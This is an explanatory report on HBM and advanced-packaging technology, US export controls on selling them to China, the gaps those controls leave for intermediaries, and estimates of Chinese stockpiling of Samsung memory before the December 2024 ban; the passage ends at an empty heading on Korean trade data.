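# How Chinese chipmakers obtain export-controlled high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging through intermediaries

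## What do high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging do in an AI chip?

An AI accelerator is a processor for training and running large machine-learning models. Most accelerators combine, in one package, one or more logic dies, which do the computing, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold data and supply it to the logic dies. Different companies make the logic dies and the HBM, often in different countries, and a third company may package them together. Since December 2024, US rules have barred the sale of HBM stacks to China. The rules most affect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, which has been cut off from US-linked supply since 2020. Analysts who opened Huawei's Ascend accelerators have still found HBM stacks from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese firms bought much of that memory before the ban, but industry researchers believe some of it came later,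 through distributors, design firms and packaging companies outside mainland China.

### From DRAM dies to a stack

HBM uses the same kind of memory cell as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, but it is assembled differently. The research group Epoch AI describes the main steps. The manufacturer etches vertical holes through a DRAM wafer and fills them with copper to make wires, called through-silicon vias, that run from one face of the silicon to the other. It glues the wafer to a carrier for support, grinds it down to tens of microns thick, and cuts it into separate dies. Then it stacks the dies, commonly eight or twelve high, and bonds them with tiny solder bumps between the layers. A base die at the bottom handles the traffic between the memory and the processor.

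The finished stack is about the size of a fingernail. It is hard to make reliably because a fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer had a 99% chance of having no faults, about 92% of eight-layer stacks and 89% of twelve-layer stacks would work.

According to *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026), the American processor company AMD began work on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the mid-2000s, and its partner SK Hynix produced the first HBM chip in December 2013. The first product to use HBM was a graphics processor for video games. Nvidia brought HBM to the data centre with the Tesla P100 in 2016, and every major maker of AI chips now relies on it.

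High-bandwidth memory (HBM) moves data faster than ordinary memory because it has many more data wires. Bandwidth, the amount of data moved per second, is the number of data wires multiplied by the speed of each. A standard DDR5 module, the kind in a desktop computer, has 64 data wires and moves about 51 gigabytes per second when each wire carries 6.4 billion bits per second. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data wires and, at the same speed per wire, moves about 819 gigabytes per second, sixteen times as much. An ordinary circuit board can't fit that many wires in so small a space, so the stack has to sit right beside the processor on a surface with much finer wiring. The short distance also saves power.

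Successive generations of HBM have mostly raised the speed per wire. An HBM2E stack reaches roughly 410 to 460 gigabytes per second, HBM3 reaches 819, and HBM3E reaches about 1.2 terabytes (TB) per second, all over 1,024 wires. HBM4, the newest, doubles the number of wires to 2,048. Faisal (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* that Huawei plans to present a custom design with 4,096 wires at a conference in February 2027, though a conference paper is little evidence of when a factory could produce the design in volume.

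### Why generating text depends on bandwidth

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, in a stage called decode. For each new token, the chip must reread the model's weights (the numbers set during training) from memory, along with the key-value cache, a running record of the conversation so far. Fetching each weight takes far more work than doing the arithmetic on it.

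Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE is a "mixture of experts" model, which means it uses only some of its weights for each token. It uses 39 billion of its 718 billion weights, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on the company's AI server system. At one byte per weight, the chip reads 39 gigabytes per token. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main accelerator of 2025, can read 3.2 TB per second from memory, so this takes about 12 milliseconds. The arithmetic requires two operations per weight, or about 78 billion in total. At the 800 trillion operations per second that Tom's Hardware gives for the 910C, that takes about a tenth of a millisecond. With a single user, the computing circuits would therefore sit idle more than 99% of the time.

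This is a simplified case. The whole model would fill at least six 910Cs, and spreading the weights over more chips shortens the wait because more memory stacks are read at once. Operators also process many users' requests together, so the chips can read weights once for all of them. But each conversation has its own key-value cache to read, and in a model of this type different requests use different portions of the weights. Huawei's engineers write that even with these techniques, memory bandwidth often limits decode.

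Slower memory reduces performance much less during prefill, the stage in which the model takes in the user's prompt. The chip can process thousands of prompt tokens in one pass over the weights, which keeps the computing circuits busy. Huawei has built its latest product line around this difference.

### CoWoS-class packaging, step by step

The process that joins logic and memory is usually called CoWoS, the name used by the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC. It stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of assembly. Competitors offer equivalents, and "CoWoS-class packaging" refers to all of them.

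A chip factory makes a wafer of logic dies, tests each one with fine probes, and cuts out those that work. No die can be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so a designer who wants more computing power places two or more side by side. Interposers come from a separate wafer. An interposer is usually a thin slab of silicon with no transistors, only copper wiring dense enough for the memory's thousand or so connections.

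Machines then place the logic dies and finished HBM stacks on the interposer and solder them down through thousands of microscopic bumps. Resin fills the gaps underneath. The packaging company then mounts each loaded interposer on a substrate, a small laminated board that spreads the connections far enough apart for a server's circuit board, and usually adds a metal lid or stiffener. Finally, it tests the complete package under power, checks the links between logic and memory, and sorts the packages by result. A package with a few faulty computing cores may still sell as a lower grade.

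A package that fails outright is expensive because the good memory on it is normally lost too. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of Huawei's packages are good, and Grunewald and Akula estimate 70%, though these figures are more assumptions than measurements. Packaging is nonetheless a Chinese strength. Firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for the world's designers for decades, and Epoch AI regards HBM supply as the near-term limit on Huawei's output.

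### The stack as an article of trade

The memory maker finishes and tests an HBM stack before packaging starts, so a company can buy stacks in one country and have them attached in another. Stacks are not normally made for one customer, unlike logic dies, which carry their designer's circuits and are useless to anyone else. Each generation of HBM follows a published industry standard, so a stack will work with any processor whose memory interface matches its generation and size.

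The stacks are also small for their value. Epoch AI assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte, or $240 for a 16-gigabyte stack. Grunewald and Akula value seven million Samsung stacks at over $1 billion, or more than $140 each. At those prices, 10,000 stacks, enough for 1,250 of Huawei's 910Cs, would cost roughly $1.4 million to $2.4 million. Grunewald and Akula say memory now makes up half the production cost of an AI chip. They also point out that Washington could control memory separately because it is made separately. Separate manufacture also helps anyone trying to get round the control.

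Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, account for 97% of the wafers that go into HBM. SK Hynix is the largest of the three, but Samsung is China's number one supplier, according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

Several other businesses may operate between the memory maker and the finished accelerator. A distributor buys chips from the manufacturer and resells them, typically holding inventory and giving credit to customers too small for the manufacturer to deal with directly. CoAsia Electronics is Samsung's sole distributor of HBM in Greater China, according to Patel and colleagues. A chip design service firm, such as Taiwan's Faraday, turns a customer's specification into a design that a factory can make. It often also books the factory's capacity, buys the memory and delivers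 the finished chips. A packaging house, or OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), joins and tests chips for other companies. SPIL, also Taiwanese, is one of the large ones.

The roles overlap. Epoch AI lists Faraday as a Samsung distributor, while Patel and colleagues describe it as a design service company, and a firm that buys memory for its clients' chips could fairly be called either. Patel and colleagues place CoAsia, Faraday and SPIL together in an alleged route for Samsung memory into China. Each company does ordinary work, and many lawful custom chips pass through the same kinds of companies. But with this many intermediaries, the memory maker may never deal with the company that ends up using its stacks.

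### What Huawei's Ascend chips carry

Which memory can go into which accelerator depends on the design of the chip, and Huawei's designs have changed a good deal between generations.

| Chip | Memory capacity | Bandwidth | Stacks | Likely memory type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s (inferred) | 4 (inferred) | HBM2E |
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 8 | Mostly HBM2E |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB; 112 GB on one card | 1.6 TB/s; 1.4 TB/s on that card | Not published | Huawei's HiBL 1.0, probably not true HBM |
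| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB or 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 4 | Huawei's HiZQ 2.0; HBM3 class or better |
| Ascend 960DT (due early 2027) | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | Not published | Reportedly HiZQ |

The 910C is the best documented. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes two identical logic dies that share eight memory stacks. Two papers by users of the chip give 64 GB of memory and 1.6 TB per second of bandwidth for each die: *AMLA* (2025), on a faster way of running one step of a language model, and *SMC-AI* (2026), on simulating atoms. The whole package therefore has 128 GB and 3.2 TB per second, or 16 GB and 400 GB per second for each stack.

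At 400 gigabytes per second over 1,024 wires, each wire carries about 3.1 billion bits per second. That speed is consistent with HBM2E, since it is more than the older HBM2 standard allows and about half what HBM3 can do. Epoch AI also describes the memory that Chinese firms bought before the ban as largely Samsung HBM2E, in eight-high stacks of 16 GB. The memory could still be a newer stack running below its full speed, and the calculation doesn't show who made it.

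Huawei uses more stacks to make up for its older generation of memory. According to *SMC-AI*, Nvidia's H800, a version of its H100 for the Chinese market, reaches 3.35 TB per second with 80 GB of HBM3. It does so with five stacks, while the 910C needs eight.

Less information is available about the 910B. Epoch AI lists it with 64 GB of memory. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025), the 910C combines two 910B chips, so it is reasonable to infer that the 910B has half the 910C's memory stacks and bandwidth.

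In his 2025 keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, announced two chips in the 950 series with the same logic die but different memory. The 950PR, for prefill, uses the cheaper HiBL 1.0, and the 950DT, for decode and training, uses the faster HiZQ 2.0. Xu called both memories HBM, but Epoch AI doubts that the 950PR uses HBM. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies for HBM, and the chip's low bandwidth is closer to that of LPDDR, the memory in phones. The scarcity of HBM in China would explain the choice. TrendForce reports that the Atlas 350, a card built on the 950PR, has 112 GB of this memory with a bandwidth of 1.4 TB per second.

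The 950DT needs real, fast HBM. Each of its four stacks must deliver 1 TB per second, two and a half times as much as a stack in the 910C. Huawei lists 144 GB and 96 GB versions, both with the full 4 TB per second of bandwidth. Epoch AI infers that the 96 GB version uses four shorter stacks of 24 GB, because a 144 GB chip with one dead stack would have 108 GB and only 3 TB per second.

The published figures for the 960DT come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026), a Russian trade report that relays The Register. They match the figures that Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* listed for the 960 a year earlier. Eight 36 GB stacks, each as fast as HBM3E, would produce exactly these totals, but Huawei has not confirmed that layout.

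The number of stacks per chip determines how many chips a given supply of memory can fill. A million 16 GB stacks would fill 125,000 packages of the 910C. 100,000 of those would work under Epoch AI's assumption about packaging losses, or 87,500 under Grunewald and Akula's. None of the stacks could be used in the 950DT, because even the smaller version of that chip needs 24 GB in each position and memory more than twice as fast.

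## What do the export rules forbid, and what do they leave open?

US rules forbid selling bare HBM stacks to China without a licence and forbid nearly all chip sales to Huawei. But most Chinese companies can buy HBM without a licence if it comes in the same package as a processor that is weak enough. Memory makers may also sell bare stacks to non-Chinese companies in places such as Taiwan, unless the makers have reason to know that the stacks are meant for a Chinese firm.

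The HBM ban comes from *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule that deals mostly with chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, announced the rule on 2 December 2024 and gave exporters until 31 December to comply with the HBM provisions. The bureau said that restricting HBM would slow production of China's own AI chips, which rely on imports of the memory.

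### Does the ban cover HBM2E?

The US government keeps a numbered list of controlled goods, on which HBM is entry 3A090.c. The entry covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre:

*memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area (mm²)*

Both figures are measured for the stack if it is bare, or for the package if the memory is inside one. Memory that doesn't follow the published industry standards also counts as HBM if it exceeds the threshold.

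The bureau limited bandwidth density because chipmakers could easily have designed around a limit on bandwidth alone by using more stacks, each smaller and slower, to reach the same total. Density also separates HBM from ordinary DRAM, which moves far less data for its size.

The formula contradicts Patel and colleagues' statement that the ban covers only memory "more advanced than HBM2E", which would have let Samsung go on selling HBM2E, the type that most 910Cs appear to use, to any Chinese company other than Huawei. An HBM2E stack measures roughly 10 by 11 millimetres, and HBM3 and HBM3E stacks roughly 11 by 11.

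| Memory | Bandwidth per stack | Approximate area | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Area at which density would fall to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E, slower | 410 GB/s | 110 mm² | 3.7 | 205 mm² |
| HBM2E, faster | 460 GB/s | 110 mm² | 4.2 | 230 mm² |
| HBM3 | 819 GB/s | 121 mm² | 6.8 | 410 mm² |
| HBM3E | 1,200 GB/s | 121 mm² | 9.9 | 600 mm² |

The result doesn't depend on exact dimensions, because even the slower HBM2E stack would need to be nearly twice its actual size to fall below the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security also wrote in the rule that "all HBM stacks currently in production exceed this threshold," and memory makers were still producing HBM2E at the time. Patel and colleagues are therefore wrong on this point, and a bare HBM2E stack has needed a licence for China since the end of 2024.

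### How a US rule binds Korean factories

The US uses the foreign direct product rule to claim authority over memory stacks shipped from South Korea to China, even if they never enter the United States. Under the version that applies to HBM, a foreign-made chip falls under US law if its maker directly used certain American technology or software, or if the factory, or a major piece of equipment in it, is a product of American technology.

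Practically every modern memory factory meets the second condition. In discussing a related rule on chipmaking equipment, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded from supply-chain data that American tools are so common that one can presume any integrated circuit was made with at least one of them. The equipment rules exempt exporters in certain allied countries that can impose their own controls, but the HBM provisions contain no such exemption.

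Whether a particular sale needs a licence depends on where the stack is going and who is buying it.

| Sale of a bare stack | US licence needed? | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| To a Chinese company in China | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| To a foreign-owned company's site in China | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| To a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Singapore | Yes, if the seller knows who owns it | Presumption of denial |
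| To a Taiwanese company in Taiwan, for its own use | No | None |

"China" in the table also covers Macau and every country in Country Group D:5 of the US regulations, a group under US arms embargoes that includes Russia and Iran. Hong Kong counts as part of China. The licence requirement also applies to transfers within any of these places, meaning a change of user or use. As written, the rule requires a Chinese company to get US permission before reselling a stack to another Chinese company. The US would probably struggle to enforce this against two firms with no business outside China.

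The last row of the table shows the first gap in the rules. A Korean memory maker can sell stacks to a Taiwanese distributor or design firm without seeking approval, unless it knows that a Chinese company will receive them. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes having reason to know, and sellers must investigate warning signs ("red flags" in the regulations) before they ship.

The December 2024 rule added eight red flags, and several describe intermediaries. One is an order whose final owner is uncertain, as when a distributor with no factory orders equipment that only a factory could use. Another is a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List, the US list of organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. A third is a new customer that requests an item designed for a company now on that list. This last flag works well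 for logic dies but is of little use for HBM, because stacks are not normally made for one customer.

### The licence exception for older memory

An exception in the rule allows some HBM into China without a licence. It covers only exporters from the US or a group of close allies that includes South Korea, and only memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A US government notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), describes the eligible products as "certain less advanced HBM units".

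On a stack of 110 square millimetres, a density of 3.3 corresponds to 363 gigabytes per second. The older HBM2 standard falls within that limit, but HBM2E does not. Slower HBM2E misses it narrowly: a stack running at 410 gigabytes per second would qualify if its area were more than 124 square millimetres, about 13% larger than assumed. This second threshold may be the source of the idea that HBM2E is exempt.

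The Bureau of Industry and Security attached conditions intended to keep the memory from going astray:

- The company that designed the finished chip must buy the stacks itself. Sales to distributors do not qualify.
- The exporter must ship the stacks straight to the packaging site, and the site may not be at a Chinese plant that also makes advanced chips.
- If the packaging house is American or from an allied country or Taiwan, it must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the result to the named designer.
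- Any other packaging house, including a Chinese one, must send the finished packages back to the exporter, who counts the stacks in them. If more than 1% are missing, the exporter must stop dealing with the designer and the packaging house until it has an explanation, and must report the matter within 60 days if it can't get one.
- The finished chip must fall below the performance thresholds for AI processors, with a narrow allowance for work done on behalf of customers outside China.

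A Chinese designer that is not on the Entity List can apparently use this exception, but a distributor such as CoAsia cannot. The bureau wrote that it excluded distributors because shipments through them carry a greater risk of diversion. But these safeguards apply only to companies that rely on the exception. A sale of stacks to a Taiwanese company in Taiwan needs no licence and therefore no exception, so nobody has to count the stacks afterwards.

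### When memory and a processor share a package

The HBM entry does not cover a package that contains both HBM and logic if the package's "dominant function" is processing. Such a package counts as a processor, and its computing power determines whether it needs a licence. The bureau reasoned that the existing controls on processors would suffice once the memory was part of one. It also noted that some HBM goes into consumer electronics unrelated to advanced AI.

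The processor controls rest on two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres, counting only dies that use the three-dimensional transistors of modern manufacturing. A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if it meets any row of this table:

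| Entry | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 up to 5.92 |

Chips that are not designed or sold for data centres fall outside both entries if their TPP is below 4,800.

A hypothetical chip with a 400-square-millimetre logic die that performs 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 100 × 8 = 800 and a performance density of 800 ÷ 400 = 2. The chip passes because no row of the table starts below a TPP of 1,600. By comparison, the 910C performs 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 12,800.

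Adding four HBM2E stacks to the hypothetical chip would give it 64 gigabytes of memory and about 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, the same as an Ascend 910B. Its TPP would still be 800 and its performance density would still be 2, because neither measure includes memory. The exporter would need a licence to ship the four stacks to China loose, but not to ship them attached to this processor.

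The rule still treats memory as HBM if it is permanently attached to a logic die that serves only as a control interface, so adding a token processor would not be enough. For packages between that case and a genuine accelerator, the rule has no numerical test for which function is dominant. Officials could argue that a package with a lot of memory and very little computing power exists mainly to hold memory, but they would have to do so case by case.

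The bureau left packages that combine HBM with a processor to the processor controls, which made commercial sense. Packaging companies normally lose the memory when a package fails, so the bureau had some reason to assume that attached memory would stay attached. Analysts have since reported decoy packages, in which HBM is shipped on a weak processor so that someone can remove it later. A stack removed in China would become bare HBM again, and reselling it would require a licence, but the exporter would already have completed a sale that looked lawful.

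The rules also leave some uncertainty about the step before packaging. A Chinese designer that buys bare stacks for delivery to a packaging house in Taiwan needs a licence or an exception, because the restriction also applies to Chinese companies abroad. It is less clear whether the same requirement applies when a Taiwanese design service firm buys the stacks in its own name, attaches them to a chip and sells the finished package to a Chinese client. The memory maker could argue that its customer was Taiwanese and that the Chinese client received only a processor. The bureau could reply that the stacks were always destined for a Chinese company and that the memory maker knew it.

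### The foundry rule of January 2025

Six weeks after the HBM ban, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule on contract chipmakers (foundries) and packaging houses. It targeted customers who misreport how powerful their chips are. A foundry often sees only the die, and a customer can have another company combine several modest dies into a powerful package. The bureau wrote that it had seen persistent attempts to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

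Under the rule, a foundry or packaging house that exports a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or later, or with three-dimensional transistors, must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre processor. There are three ways to overcome this presumption.

The simplest option is a statement of the chip's performance from a trusted designer. The bureau's list of 33 approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek, but no Chinese companies. Other designers based in Taiwan or certain allied countries can count as "authorised" if they have no Chinese parent and provide information that the foundry passes to the US government every quarter. Taiwan's design service firms are not among the 33, but they could qualify as authorised.

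The foundry can also package the chip itself, outside China, and attest that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Or one of 24 approved packaging houses can package it and make the same attestation. The approved houses include Amkor, Powertech, Samsung, TSMC and ASE Technology Holding, the parent of SPIL. None of the big Chinese packaging houses is on the list.

HBM has only a small effect on whether a chip passes. A chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors passes with or without it. The limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029, but only for chips without HBM. An earlier warning sign was a chip with both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but the bureau later found that restricted chips can have fewer transistors.

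Suppose the hypothetical chip is made on a 16-nanometre process that fits 30 million transistors per square millimetre. Its 400-square-millimetre die would have about 12 billion transistors, well under the limit. An approved packaging house could attach four HBM2E stacks and overcome the presumption by truthfully attesting to the transistor count. If the chip were made on an older process with flat transistors, the presumption would not apply.

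The foundry rule therefore makes it harder to obtain powerful dies under false pretences. It does much less about weak dies with valuable memory attached, because transistor counts, like TPP, exclude memory. Its main benefit here may be its reporting requirements. Foundries must report the names of authorised designers, their products and the quantities sold, and fill in a questionnaire about each designer. The questions include whether a freight forwarder is the final destination and whether a party appears to be paying too much.

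### What changed in 2026

The amendments of January 2025, January 2026 and April 2026 changed the rules around the HBM threshold but left the threshold at 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the US reviews licences for some powerful AI chips in January 2026, from presuming denial to considering them case by case. The policy covers chips exported from the US to China with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau gives Nvidia's H200, which carries HBM3E, as an example. Exporters must have the chips tested by an independent American laboratory, and they may ship no more than half as many to China as they have shipped to customers in the US.

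This is the only place where memory bandwidth affects how a finished processor is treated. Bandwidth has no effect on weak processors, which need no licence. Under the policy, a Chinese company may be able to buy an H200 with six stacks of HBM3E, while an application to sell the same company a single HBM2E stack still faces a presumption of denial. The bare stack is more useful to Huawei, because it can go into an Ascend.

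The second change of the year postponed a deadline. Non-Chinese designers were to lose their easy "authorised" status on 13 April 2026 unless they applied for full approval, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer that has applied keeps the status for 180 days from its application. The extension also shows that the presumption in the foundry rule remains in force, although the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion framework, the worldwide chip-licensing system issued in the same week as the rule.

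The December 2024 rule includes a temporary general licence that lets foreign-owned companies in China keep assembling and testing products with HBM for customers elsewhere. The licence expires on 31 December 2026.

### Why Huawei is a separate case

The rules above apply to Chinese companies in general. Huawei has faced much stricter rules since 2020, and neither the density threshold nor the treatment of combined packages helps it.

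The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. The listing cut Huawei off from American goods, but foreign factories could still supply most of what it wanted, and TSMC kept making its processors. In May 2020 the department extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American technology. Huawei could still buy other companies' standard chips, such as memory, until the department restricted those too in August 2020. Since then, a foreign-made chip has needed a licence if it was made with American technology or equipment and Huawei is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the user. The same applies if the chip will go into something Huawei makes or orders.

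This version of the foreign direct product rule covers every generation of HBM and sets no minimum performance. Selling HBM to Huawei requires a licence whether it is a bare stack or packaged with a weak processor. In 2024, Samsung was legally selling HBM2E to other Chinese companies, but it would have needed a licence to sell the same stacks to Huawei. Samsung memory in an Ascend chip built in 2025 therefore probably came through another buyer, who may have bought it before or after the general ban.

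The Entity List restricts companies by name, so a listed company can try to avoid the restrictions by using new companies. In September 2025 the bureau extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. It suspended the change that November as part of a trade truce with China, and the suspension was due to run until 9 November 2026. Even when in force, an ownership test would not cover a friendly supplier in which Huawei holds no shares.

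### What remains unlawful when the package passes

A low TPP exempts a package only from licence requirements based on the product itself. The sale can still be illegal because of who receives the package, how they will use it, or what the parties have told the authorities.

Supplying Huawei through another company is illegal if the seller knows or has reason to know where the goods will end up. It is also illegal to supply goods that the seller knows or has reason to know are for certain uses in China, including supercomputers, advanced chip production, and military applications. US regulations also forbid transactions intended to evade the controls, so a company that ships HBM on a weak processor because it plans to have the memory removed can't rely on the processor's low score to make the shipment legal.

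False statements are a separate offence. Exporters of bare HBM must identify it by its entry number on the commercial invoice, so describing it as ordinary memory would be a violation, as would giving a false transistor count or a false name for the final customer. Anyone further along the chain who knowingly sells, transports, finances or services the goods after a violation also commits one. In May 2025 the bureau applied this principle to the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, warning that they had probably been made in breach of US rules and that companies using them without permission risked penalties.

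Most of these prohibitions depend on what someone knew, so a chain of intermediaries makes them hard to enforce. The memory maker sold to a distributor, the distributor sold to a design firm, and the design firm had a packaging house attach the stacks to a working chip. Each company can produce invoices for an ordinary transaction with the next. Investigators who find a Samsung stack inside an Ascend chip have good evidence that someone broke the law, but they still have to show which company knew.

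### Korean and Taiwanese law

The two places where most of this trade begins have their own export controls, but neither copied the American ban on HBM when it took effect.

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires permits for strategic goods and largely follows lists agreed by groups of countries. The US set its density threshold unilaterally, and it was not part of those lists. A separate Korean law protects "national core technologies", including advanced methods of designing and making DRAM. It can stop an engineer or a company from taking know-how to China, but it isn't aimed at the sale of finished chips. Samsung and SK Hynix have therefore had to stop selling HBM to China mainly because of American law. Both have strong reasons to obey it because they depend on American equipment and customers, but the US government is mainly responsible for investigating suspicious sales.

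Taiwan has moved closer to the US position on particular companies. Taiwanese firms need a government permit to export strategic high-tech goods to foreign entities on a list kept by Taiwan's trade authority. In June 2025 the authority added 601 names, including Huawei, several Huawei subsidiaries and SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors. Until then, a Taiwanese company that supplied Huawei mainly risked American penalties. It may now also face Taiwanese prosecutors, who can question its staff and seize its records far more easily than American officials can.

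The listing came about six months after the HBM ban took effect, too late to cover anything shipped in the first half of 2025. It also has the same weakness as the Entity List, because it applies only to the recipients it names. Under the list, a Taiwanese firm needs no permit to sell a low-powered chip with HBM to an unlisted Chinese company, even if the memory later reaches Huawei, unless the authorities can show that Huawei was the intended customer from the start.

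## How did Chinese firms stockpile Samsung memory before the ban took effect?

Chinese companies bought most of the stockpile from Samsung before the end of 2024, when most of them could still do so legally. They had months of warning that a ban was coming, and Samsung had HBM stacks to spare because Nvidia, the biggest buyer, got most of its supply from SK Hynix. The best-known estimate, 13 million stacks, comes from a single research firm, SemiAnalysis. The available sales and trade figures are consistent with it but can't confirm it.

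### Months of warning

Before December 2024, the US had no countrywide restriction on HBM sales to China. The 2022 and 2023 controls focused on AI processors and chipmaking equipment, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Those controls limited memory sales only for certain users and uses.

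Grunewald and Akula write that the US government signalled the HBM ban for nine months before imposing it. On 31 July 2024, Bloomberg's *U.S. weighs new restrictions on China's access to AI memory chips* reported that officials might announce the ban by late August and that it would cover HBM2 and everything newer.

Huawei, Baidu and a number of Chinese start-ups had been stockpiling Samsung HBM since early 2024, according to three unnamed sources cited in *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024), a Reuters story carried by Dawn. Tencent and some satellite makers were also buying it. Most of the demand was for HBM2E, then two generations behind the best available.

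The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the ban in December, four months after the Bloomberg report, and then gave exporters almost a month to comply. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025, blames slow negotiations between US agencies and compares the result to "attacking without the surprise". Grunewald and Akula accept that moving faster would have meant less support from allies, but think speed mattered more.

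### Why Samsung had memory to sell

Of the three HBM makers, only Samsung had both HBM available and a strong reason to sell it to China. Micron had stopped selling HBM there after Beijing banned its chips from critical infrastructure in 2023. SK Hynix had sold all of its HBM for 2024 and nearly all for 2025, mostly newer generations for customers such as Nvidia.

Samsung had struggled to make its newest memory meet Nvidia's requirements. In January 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still said that Samsung had to "engineer a new design" (The Edge Malaysia, *Samsung warns of slow AI chip sales in 1Q*, 2025). Samsung did supply HBM3 for Nvidia's H20, but Nvidia made that chip for the Chinese market, so even these sales depended on Chinese demand.

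One of Reuters' sources said that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. Analysts cited by The Edge Malaysia put the share at about 20% but did not say what period that covered.

### Where the figure of 13 million comes from

In April 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks before any ban. That September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) reported in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Samsung had supplied 11.4 million of those stacks directly to China, including 7 million between the announcement of the ban and its enforcement. They attributed the remaining 1.6 million to other suppliers and "methods of shipment".

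The first article says all 13 million stacks went to Huawei, while the second says they went to China and that Samsung's other Chinese customers passed their stacks on to Huawei. The second article is also inconsistent about timing. It places the 7 million stacks in the one-month gap, but then says Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter".

Other publications have repeated the estimate, which can make it look better supported than it is. Grunewald and Akula write that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung before the final month, in addition to the 7 million. That would mean all 13 million came from Samsung, but SemiAnalysis's breakdown leaves only 4.4 million Samsung stacks for the earlier period.

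### Checking the estimate against HBM sales

Samsung does not publish the number of stacks it sells to China, but an outsider can estimate it from revenue:

*stacks = world HBM sales × Samsung's share × China's share of Samsung's HBM sales ÷ price per stack*

Epoch AI has estimated the first term by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's estimated market share, then checking the results against published annual totals. For example, SK Hynix disclosed that HBM made up 40% of its DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI puts world HBM sales at $7.5 billion for that quarter and uses Micron's figure of about $18 billion for the year.

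Suppose Samsung had 40% of the world HBM market, a round number chosen for illustration, and made 20% to 30% of its HBM sales in China. Its Chinese HBM sales in 2024 would then have been $1.4 billion to $2.2 billion. At the prices of $140 to $240 per stack used earlier, that would buy between 6 million and 15 million stacks. SemiAnalysis's figure of 11.4 million falls within this range, but the range also includes figures little more than half as large. The China share may also include memory for Nvidia's H20, which would not have gone into the stockpile.

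The same prices show how large the reported purchases were compared with the whole market.

| Reported purchase | Approximate value | Share of world HBM sales |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million stacks from Samsung, late 2024 | $1.0–1.7 billion | 13–22% of the fourth quarter |
| 11.4 million stacks from Samsung | $1.6–2.7 billion | 9–15% of 2024 |
| 13 million stacks from all suppliers | $1.8–3.1 billion | 10–17% of 2024 |

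The last two rows are calculated as if Chinese firms bought everything in 2024, although SemiAnalysis gives no starting date. These shares are large but plausible for a supplier with few other customers for its older memory.

Samsung more likely shipped the 7 million stacks over the whole quarter than in December alone. That many stacks would have been worth 40% to 67% of what all HBM makers together sold in an average month of that quarter, so Samsung could have shipped them in one month only by drawing on stacks built up earlier. Shipping them over the full quarter would not have required that inventory.

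### What Korean trade data add

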